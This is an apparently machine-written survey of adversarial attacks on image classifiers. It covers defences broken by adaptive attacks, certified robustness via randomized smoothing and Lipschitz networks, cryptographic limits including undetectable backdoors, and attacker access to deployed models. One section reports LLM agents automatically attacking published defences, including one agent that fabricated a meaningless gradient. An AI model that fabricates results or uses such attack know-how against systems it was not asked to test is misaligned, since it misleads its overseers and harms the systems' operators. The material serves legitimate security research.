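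| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, which leaves no gradient with respect to the pixel. Athalye's team computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding and found the encoded network no more robust than an ordinary one. The encoding had blocked the gradients used by the usual attack, but small changes to the image could still fool the network.

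Attackers defeated random resizing and padding by averaging over the defence's random choices. Its designers had considered an attack over many such choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Another randomised defence, which its designers had tested only against single-step attacks, fell to 0% accuracy under an attack that used more steps and averaged gradients.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model to move each input towards an image resembling the training data. Only Defense-GAN partly withstood attack, with 55% accuracy on MNIST. Its central idea still failed, because Athalye's team found adversarial examples among the images that the generative model itself could produce, and a perfect version of the defence would pass these through unchanged. The actual defence searched imperfectly and so altered these images, which hindered the attack.

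The two defences that kept their claimed robustness both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). The other, a variant that needs less computation, kept 15% at half that perturbation size, close to the 16% its designers had reported. Both change the network's weights, so neither is an add-on. Both had also been tested against strong attacks before publication, which is a large part of why their claims held up.

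Adding another mechanism to adversarial training sometimes made the result worse. Adversarially trained networks with thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy in their designers' tests but 30% under the new attack. The attack used in training had been too weak, as it was for networks trained only on FGSM.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a single-step attack beating one with many steps, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes failing. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences with obfuscated gradients display none of the signs, so passing all five checks doesn't rule out the problem.

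### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Designers responded by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any new defences were tested against an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. These newer defences should have lasted if poor testing had been the only problem.

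The team selected thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, the team took only one. It reported results for every defence it had initially selected. All thirteen lost much of their claimed robustness, and most ended up no better than a baseline network without the defence. The team contacted the designers of all thirteen. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

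One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, obscured gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept. This makes the network's scores jump, and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version, against perturbations of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over many random points near each image, which smoothed out the jumps. Adversarial training alone gives roughly 45% to 50% accuracy at this perturbation size, so the added mechanism had removed nearly all the network's robustness.

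Another defence, The Odds are Odd, was a detector added to a network. It adds random noise to an image and checks how far the class scores shift, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than photographs. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr's team noticed that standard attacks were detectable for one of two reasons. PGD continues until the network is abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. The team instead made the image's scores match those of an ordinary photograph from another class. That reduced detection to 17%, and also accounting for the noise reduced it to zero, below the detector's rate of false alarms on ordinary images.

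The thirteen defences also included a generative classifier, the kind of model that Nguyen's team had suggested as a remedy for fooling images. It used three networks and calculated four scores for every class from random samples. Standard attacks did poorly against it. But the scores varied so much from run to run that it misclassified 5% to 10% of *unaltered* test images on any given try, and an attacker could submit the same picture until it made a mistake. Using more samples would fix this but slow classification, so the team testing the defences looked for a more reliable attack.

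None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique. They were usually simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Those papers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing the attack's objective. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the fault lay in how designers tested their defences, and that no single attack would have defeated all thirteen.

Such errors continued. SABRE, a defence that filters an image's frequencies and reconstructs the input, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Carlini responded that year with a paper subtitled "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre", listed in Gwern Branwen's bibliography, the *‘adversarial examples’ directory*. If fixing one line is enough to break the defence, its apparent strength came from a bug rather than its design.

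### Can language models break defences unaided?

Tramèr's team thought that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each one had to suit a particular defence. An add-on defence that takes an expert weeks to break may still deter most attackers, so automation would matter to anyone relying on one. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents, language models that write and run code, can do the expert's work.

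To build it, Carlini and colleagues used automatic filters to narrow 612,495 scientific papers to 1,652 that might describe a defence. From these they selected by hand 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other. Most of the code would not run after a few hours' work, often because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten real defences to be easy to understand.

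An agent receives the code for a defence, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if accuracy on them falls below half the clean accuracy. Most of the human attacks above reduced accuracy further than that.

General-purpose coding agents broke nothing. The team then built an agent that works in stages, first getting the defence to run, then obtaining a gradient, then trying a single-step attack and finally one with many steps. The best results from the first version of March 2025 and the conference version of that July, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented, were:

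| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns comes mostly from the real defences' code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and found gradients for 22, but only 13 of its single-step attacks and 11 of its final attacks worked. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The agent also had trouble with obfuscated gradients, and never worked out how to repair a gradient that existed but didn't point in a useful direction. In one case it made up a gradient that was just the sum of the image's pixels.

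A defence that survived these agents might therefore have survived because its code was old or untidy. The agents' successes also need caution, because some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much. The team may also have run some defences with poor settings, and it warns that a success on the benchmark does not prove a defence is broken.

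Nobody appears to have published a score for a model released in 2026. The project's public table of results, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores above are more than a year old and probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents with a library of earlier attacks devised new ones that beat more than 30 published methods, but the targets were language models, not image classifiers.

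### Did the failures depend on convolution?

Most of these defences used convolutional classifiers, so the record can't directly show how often the same defences would have failed with other architectures. The attacks need only a gradient or an approximation to one, which non-convolutional networks also provide.

One of the ten detectors reduced each MNIST digit to its first few principal components. It passed these to a fully connected network because the reduction destroys the arrangement of pixels that convolutional filters rely on. Fooling the network took perturbations nearly three times as large with 25 components as with all 784. Even so, Carlini and Wagner found it less robust than almost any ordinary, undefended convolutional network. When they turned the reduced data back into images for a convolutional network, the reduction gave no protection.

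Singla and colleagues found the opposite ranking on MNIST with their exactly shift-invariant networks, although they compared accuracy under attack rather than average distance. Together, the two results suggest that the kind of convolutional network matters at least as much as whether a network has filters.

The same study tested a defence that blurs the input by averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels. This averaging is a convolution with fixed weights, so the defended network is the original with an extra layer at the front. An adaptive attack did not need a larger perturbation than an attack on the original network.

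None of the four case studies from 2017 to 2020 tested a defence built around a vision transformer, or one that cleans images with a diffusion model (a generative model that removes noise in many small steps). Mahmood's team found that strong attacks can fool undefended transformers. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN did much the same job as a diffusion filter, but with older generative models. Their long chains of computations made them hard to attack, and the chain in a diffusion model is even longer. This is a reason to distrust early claims for diffusion filters, though it isn't evidence that they fail.

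### How far the record supports a general rule

The ten detectors, the seven ICLR defences with obfuscated gradients and the thirteen defences from 2020 make 30 in all, and every one failed at least in part. If they were a random sample of defences other than plain adversarial training, the chance of finding no sound ones among them would be about 4% if one in ten such defences were sound, and about 21% if one in twenty were. Even on this generous assumption, the record makes a high success rate very unlikely but doesn't rule out a few exceptions.

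The defences in these case studies aren't a random sample. Athalye's study comes closest, because it covered a whole category of defences at one conference and reported the two that held. But it excluded defences with proofs, which are the most likely to withstand attack. Outside such surveys, a researcher who tries to break a defence and fails has little to publish. Carlini took part in all four case studies, so they aren't independent confirmations, but the individual results are hard to doubt because the defences' designers acknowledged them.

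Many of the failures invalidate the evidence for a defence without showing that its idea is worthless, as when that evidence depended on a bug or on an attack that stopped after one step. Tramèr and colleagues make this point about their own results. They allow that some versions of the techniques they defeated might improve robustness, but reject the claim that the published tests had shown it.

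Even so, anyone who proposes a new add-on today should expect it to fail against an attacker with model access, and should have to show otherwise. As of May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still named only adversarial training and a family of defences with guarantees as having withstood adaptive attacks, and found serious limits in both.

The record provides less evidence about defences added to networks that are already robust. The attack on the detector from The Odds are Odd made an altered image's scores match those of a photograph from another class. This is easy with an ordinary network, but earlier work found it hard with adversarially trained ones. Tramèr's team therefore expected that its attack would probably fail if the detector protected an adversarially trained network, but left open whether a better attack would succeed.

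## What can be proved about defences

Add-on defences with proofs of robustness to small perturbations, measured in the ℓ2 norm, have existed since 2020. Any one of them refutes the claim that an attacker with model access always wins, however many other defences have been broken.

A proof of robustness has to cover every perturbation within the budget, including those no known attack would find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that checking this directly is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every large network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units. It instead builds a new classifier whose guarantee is easier to compute.

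### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the image x and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run each noisy copy through f and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label.

The smoothed classifier g is the ideal version of this vote, taken over all possible noise. Suppose f gives class A to a share of at least p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

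R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. R is the certified radius, and no perturbation smaller than R can change the prediction.

The theorem holds for any f, including a convolutional network with any weights. It requires the noise to be Gaussian, independent and equally strong for every pixel value, and p to be a true lower bound.

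An attacker who adds δ to the image x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it by δ. The defender knows only that f returns A on a share p of the original cloud, so the proof must cover the worst f consistent with this fact, the one that returns A least often on the moved cloud. This f returns other classes where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

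The centre of the moved cloud is closer to this boundary by the length of δ, so the share of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The worst-case f, a linear classifier, still returns the original class with probability above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other f consistent with p returns that class at least as often, so g's answer can't change within this radius. No larger radius can be proved from p alone, because for any longer perturbation there is a linear classifier with the same p for which g's answer changes.

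With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could at worst reduce the share of A from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise typically has a length of about 194, far greater than the 1.16 that the certificate covers.

The base network may still have an adversarial example much closer than 1.16. Such points can take up so little of the noise cloud that they don't change the result of the vote. This is why Sutton's team could find networks that tolerated random noise but were still easy to attack. Smoothing relies on the same tolerance, but it uses the vote as the classifier in place of the fragile base network.

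In practice, nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

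A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can make it abstain often, even within the certified radius, by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. Apart from the small sampling risk, the guarantee rules out a wrong answer, but it doesn't stop the system from abstaining. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights, σ and the whole procedure, provided the attacker can't predict the random noise the system will draw.

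### A guarantee as an add-on

Cohen and colleagues trained their base network, a ResNet-50, on noisy images. This changes the weights, so the method as they used it isn't an add-on to an already trained network. An ordinary network classifies noisy images so poorly that smoothing it gives almost no certificates.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) solved this by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of a classifier whose weights stayed fixed. The system adds noise to an image, removes as much as it can, classifies the result, and repeats this to collect votes. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network.

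Earlier input filters were designed to remove the attacker's perturbation, but adaptive attacks defeated them. The filter in denoised smoothing only has to remove noise that the defender added. If it does this badly, p falls and the system certifies fewer images, but the certificates it gives remain valid.

For a fixed ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. Certified accuracy was 31% when the designers trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's weights, using other networks as substitutes. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose weights they had never seen.

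Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results without training anything. They denoised each noisy copy with a public diffusion model, then passed it to a public classifier. They ran the diffusion model for only one step per copy because the full process tended to add details that changed what the picture showed.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets.

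| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Fixed ResNet-50 with a denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | not given | not given |
| Fixed transformer with a diffusion model (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

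Each row combines results from several noise levels, so no single system achieves every figure in it. With σ = 0.25, the diffusion system certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1, it certified 29.5% at radius 2 but only 50.0% at 0.5. At radius 3, an earlier method reached 23.4% with networks trained specially for smoothing.

The classifier in the ImageNet system was a transformer, but Carlini and colleagues also tested a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 95.2% clean accuracy. With the diffusion model placed in front of it and its weights unchanged, it had 83.8% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Without a defence, this architecture had 0% robust accuracy at the same radius. The robustly trained version on RobustBench has 66.44%, but that figure, unlike the certified one, could fall under a stronger attack.

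This is a counterexample to the argument from convolution. The convolutional network is as fragile as before, and an attacker who extracted it from the system could fool it easily. But the combined system has a guarantee that holds within the radius, even against an attacker who knows its full design and weights. An attacker may still succeed outside the radius, or on images that have no certificate.

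Later work has improved the method, often by fine-tuning the classifier instead of keeping it fixed. When Carlini's team fine-tuned the WideResNet on denoised images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8%. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to select denoised images that still seem to show the right object, and fine-tunes only on those. It reports the best results among denoised smoothing methods at every ℓ2 radius tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images used to train classifiers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary from image to image.

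*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain, but this result needs more caution. The paper reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists, and certification that is nearly ten times faster. The radius is in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. The method also replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, and a guarantee for the approximation covers the real network only if the difference between the two is also bounded.

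### Convolutional networks with a bounded response

A designer who can train a new network has another option, which is to limit how fast its scores can change. A network F is L-Lipschitz if changing the image by a given length never changes the list of scores by more than L times that length:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

If the top score exceeds the runner-up by m, the cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other by m/2 each. That change has a length of m/√2, so the attacker must change the image by at least

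R = m / (L√2).

With L = 1 and scores of 1.2 and 0.5, the certified radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. Brau and colleagues stress that computing the radius takes a single run of the network, with no added noise and no sampling error. It requires only a valid L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a corresponding radius for other p-norms.

Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than self-attention has a finite L. In this respect, convolution is easier to control than self-attention, its main alternative. It is hard, though, to find an L small enough to be useful. Multiplying the layers' separate limits gives a valid L, but if each of 20 layers can double a perturbation, the product is about a million, and the certified radius would be only 0.000007, even with a score gap of 10.

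The product stays at 1 if no layer ever lengthens a perturbation. The filter in the opening six-pixel example, with weights 1 and 2, fails this condition because it triples a row of equal values. A convolutional layer can meet the condition while still sliding small shared filters along the input. For example, a pair of filters, one with weights ½ and ½ and the other with weights ½ and −½, preserves the length of every row, and so of every perturbation. On the row 0 0 5 0 0 0, the pair produces the feature maps 0 2.5 2.5 0 0 0 and 0 −2.5 2.5 0 0 0, whose squared values add up to 25, the same as for the original row.

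A layer that preserves lengths in this way is called orthogonal. Dividing an ordinary filter's weights by its largest possible stretch would also keep L at 1, but some patterns would shrink at every layer until little of them remained. For the same reason, many designs replace the ReLU, which discards negative values, with an activation that only sorts pairs of values by size.

*Parseval Networks* (Cissé and colleagues, 2017) was an early design that pushed weights towards orthogonality during training. Cohen and colleagues judged that methods of this kind gave very loose bounds on expressive networks. Newer methods enforce the Lipschitz limit exactly. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) builds strictly 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks and certifies them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. *Enhancing Certified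 Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) makes orthogonal layers more efficient and reported the best certified robustness at the time.

*LipNeXt* (2026), a network without ordinary convolutions, reports higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and scales to more than a billion weights. The reason given for avoiding ordinary convolutions is the heavy computation needed to keep them orthogonal with existing methods, not their vulnerability to attack. The network instead shifts feature maps sideways, which is mathematically still a convolution, with a filter that contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

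Bounding a network's response makes robustness easy to prove but doesn't make the network robust. The total-brightness rule for the white and black dots is 1-Lipschitz if its weights are all 1/√d, and its certificate is exact, but the certified radius on a 28 × 28 image is only 0.036. To be robust, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network therefore also needs training that produces large gaps between scores. Even then, it can't give both dots a radius above 0.71 if it is exactly shift-invariant.

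### What the guarantees leave out

All the certified radii above are small. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.16, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by 0.003, less than one brightness step. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, more than five times as long. On smaller images, the same radius allows a larger change to each value. A change of 2/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 0.43, so the WideResNet's certificates at radius 0.5 cover all ℓ∞ perturbations of that size.

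A certificate also doesn't cover changes that are large in the chosen norm but harmless to people, such as moving a detailed photograph by one pixel. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct either. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. The classifier in the diffusion system was 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet pictures without the defence, 82.8% with σ = 0.25 and 60.0% with σ = 1. Certification is also slow. Carlini's team could run 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second on one processor, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies took about two minutes. Lipschitz networks avoid this sampling, but the designer has to train them from scratch and can't add the guarantee to an existing network.

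For ℓ∞ budgets, smoothing also needs more noise as images get larger. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved this for any noise distribution that guarantees robustness for every possible base classifier. If the gap between the top two classes' scores stays the same, the typical size of the noise in nearly all pixels must grow at least in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. With Gaussian noise and p = 0.99, a guarantee at 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image would need σ = 2.6, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

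*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows a similar limit on what can be certified. A method that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise can't certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius above the order of 1/√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that the radius doesn't scale better with d when Gaussian noise is replaced by other noise drawn independently for each pixel value from a single distribution.

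High resolution is less damaging than these results first suggest, because larger pictures also tolerate more noise. Suppose a 224 × 224 picture is an enlarged copy of a 56 × 56 one. A fixed ℓ∞ budget then requires four times as much noise on the larger picture, but averaging each 4 × 4 block divides the noise by four, so enlarging the picture loses nothing. Cohen and colleagues make the same general point. The obstacle remains for the budgets in common use, but it depends more on the number of independent details in a picture than on the pixel count.

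The theorems also leave ways around the limit. They apply only to smoothing, so they don't cover a Lipschitz network with its layers bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* itself suggests that smoothing could use more information about the base classifier than a single probability. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses the certification step to look for a way around the limit.

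### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Unlike a robust classifier, a detector can reject an altered image without identifying what it shows. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage at most doubles the size of the alterations a defence can withstand, if computing time is ignored.

His first theorem holds for any way of measuring distance. Suppose a system with a detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The following classifier, which never rejects anything on purpose, is then robust on x up to distance ε/2:

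1. Run the system on the input, and if it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search for an image within ε/2 of the input that the system accepts, and return that image's label. (If there is none, guess.)

To see why, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of the input and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the input, so it is within ε of x, and the system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. The new classifier is also at least as accurate as the original system on clean images.

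The second step requires searching through all the images around an input, which is infeasible for a deep network, so the theorem doesn't give a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to judge whether a claim about detection is plausible. If a system with a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a classifier trained on the same data can reach 90% at 4/255. The best known figure without extra data was about 79%. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Adaptive attacks had already defeated many of these detectors, including some of the ten that Carlini and Wagner tested.

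The theorem doesn't rule out an implausibly good classifier that uses unlimited computation, so the check also relies on judgement. Tramèr argues that such a classifier is unlikely to explain the claims, because the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited by data, and nobody knows how to make them much more robust through slow computation alone.

Conversely, a second theorem shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it. Searching that whole region is also infeasible, but a certificate that the label stays constant there can replace the search, which makes a provable detector possible.

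Suppose the smoothed WideResNet rejects every image whose certified radius is below 0.5. If it accepts both a photograph and an altered copy less than 1.0 away, the two certified regions overlap, so both images must get the same label. For 55.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, any perturbation shorter than 1.0 therefore leads to the correct label or a rejection. Without the option to reject, the same fixed network has a certified accuracy of only 26.1% at that distance. With rejection, however, the rate of false alarms is very high, because the system rejects or misclassifies the other 44.3% of images even without an attack.

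### Cryptographic limits and ways around them

Tramèr's theorems don't account for computing time, which is limited for real attackers and defenders. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study what happens when one side can compute far more than the other. They measure each side's computing power by the size of its circuit, which is roughly the number of elementary operations it can perform.

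In their setting, the attacker may send batches of any inputs, not only slightly perturbed ones, and the defender may flag some as suspicious. An attack is transferable if every defender below a certain size gets most of the answers wrong and flags the batch about as often as it would a natural one. A defence succeeds if every attacker below a certain size either fails to cause many errors or changes how often the defender raises a flag.

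The main theorem concerns classification tasks that circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn, with models that take at most S operations to run. For every such task, at least one of the following exists:

- a transferable attack of size proportional to S, which works against all defenders much smaller than √S
- a defence of size proportional to S, which works against all attackers much smaller than √S.

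If S is a trillion, for example, the stronger side can perform about a trillion operations and the weaker side far fewer than a million. The theorem doesn't determine which alternative holds for photographs, and it doesn't cover evenly matched opponents. An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), allowed a third alternative, a hidden watermark that lets the model's owner prove ownership.

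The team also constructed a task on which attackers do always win, assuming public-key encryption is secure. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit y and an encrypted copy of y, and the correct label is y. Learning the task is trivial because the answer is written in the input. An attacker replaces the readable bit with a random one and encrypts another random bit, which becomes the correct label. An efficient defender without the secret key can't read the encrypted bit, so it does no better than guessing. It also can't tell whether the two bits disagree, so it can't detect the attack.

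On this task, the attacker never needs to see the model, and changing the architecture can't help. Some tasks are therefore always vulnerable to attack, for reasons unrelated to convolution. But this task was constructed only for the proof, and the researchers also give a simple task for which a defence exists.

Limits on an attacker's computing power can protect the defender as well. Gluch and colleagues cite a construction by Garg and others (2020) that uses digital signatures to build a classifier whose adversarial examples no efficient attacker can find, on a task where no classifier is robust against an attacker with unlimited time. Limits on computing can also hinder the defender. Bubeck and others (2019) showed that for some tasks a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it.

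Gluch's team also proved that computing after the input arrives can help on an artificial task with many valid answers per question, under several cryptographic assumptions. A defender who does extra computation on each input withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The team describes randomized smoothing as partly a defence of this kind. The proof doesn't cover image classification, where such defences have performed poorly in practice when they lack certificates. Croce and others (2022) tested several defences that adapt to each input and found that none was better than a fixed network and all were slower.

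A defender can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without being able to detect it. A backdoor is a hidden fault that whoever trains a model plants on purpose, so that a secret change to an input produces a chosen answer. Goldwasser and others (2022) showed, under cryptographic assumptions, how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) showed how to remove the effect of backdoors without detecting them when the correct answers follow a linear rule or a low-degree polynomial.

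As a simple linear example, suppose the correct rule is to multiply the input by 3, and a backdoored model is wrong at only a few inputs, including 7. To find the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number r from a wide range, runs the model on 7 + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If neither input is a bad one, the result is 3(7 + r) − 3r = 21, which is correct. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

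Like smoothing, this method queries an untrustworthy model at random points and never relies on its answer at the point the attacker chose. It works here because the rule exactly relates the answers at different points. No such exact relation is known for the labels of photographs, so smoothing has to rely on nearby noisy copies, and its guarantee covers only small changes to the image.

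## Attacks on deployed systems and the access attackers have

The argument from convolution assumes that the attacker has the model, which is more realistic for some products than for others. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) sorts deployed systems by what their users can see. The code of an open system, such as the driving software OpenPilot, is public. Users of a closed system, such as Google Translate, can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see how it works. In some systems, the people being judged can't see the outputs either. For example, someone whose traffic passes through a company's intrusion detector may never learn whether, when or why it reacted. But every system is open to its own developers, so a dishonest employee or a thief can have full access even to a closed one.

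### Getting the model, or something close to it

If the weights are public, the attacker can compute gradients directly. Apps that run a model on the user's phone give attackers nearly the same access, because the weights have to be on the phone. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps by Sun and others, which found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. Encryption makes a model harder to extract, but the phone usually has to decrypt the model to run it.

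Developers often shrink such models through quantization, which stores their numbers at lower precision. Quantization doesn't remove the original model's vulnerabilities, and the rounding errors can add new ones, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

A closed product can also contain a public part. Suppose a company builds an image-search service on a publicly available pretrained encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The rest of the service receives only the list. An attacker who downloads the encoder can alter one picture until its list nearly matches that of another, and the service will then treat the two pictures alike, however its private components work. If the company has retrained the encoder, the attacker's copy is only an approximation,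 and the attack may fail.

Adding other kinds of input, such as text, doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attack on one kind of input can still compromise a model that combines several, and that adversarial training may require too much computation as the number of combinations grows.

An attacker who has no part of the model can still estimate its gradients by sending many slightly different images and comparing the scores. Some methods need only the final label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries per attack. Sending that many is easy if the service answers every query, but the operator can also easily notice repeated near-identical images.

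A transfer attack avoids the queries. The attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, measured how well this works on ImageNet, and whether adversarial training changes it. They used four small networks as substitutes, three convolutional and one a vision transformer, and eight larger networks as targets. Every network came in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack averaged gradients over copies of each picture at different brightness levels, which makes the result depend less on the details of one network. With a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 pictures, the targets' average accuracy was:

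| Substitute networks | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

An attacker with only ordinary substitutes and no contact with the target could reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to about a third. The figures include pictures that the targets would have misclassified anyway, so comparing the two numbers within a column is safer than comparing columns. Switching to adversarially trained substitutes lowered accuracy by another 6 points for ordinary targets, but by 35 points for adversarially trained ones.

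Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to similar features and so to a shared weakness. This fits the earlier finding by Ilyas and colleagues that useful features help perturbations transfer. The effect doesn't depend on convolution, since when both networks were adversarially trained, accuracy fell to 9.02% for attacks between convolutional networks and to 11.95% for attacks between transformers. Attacks from one family to the other also worked better when the substitute was adversarially trained.

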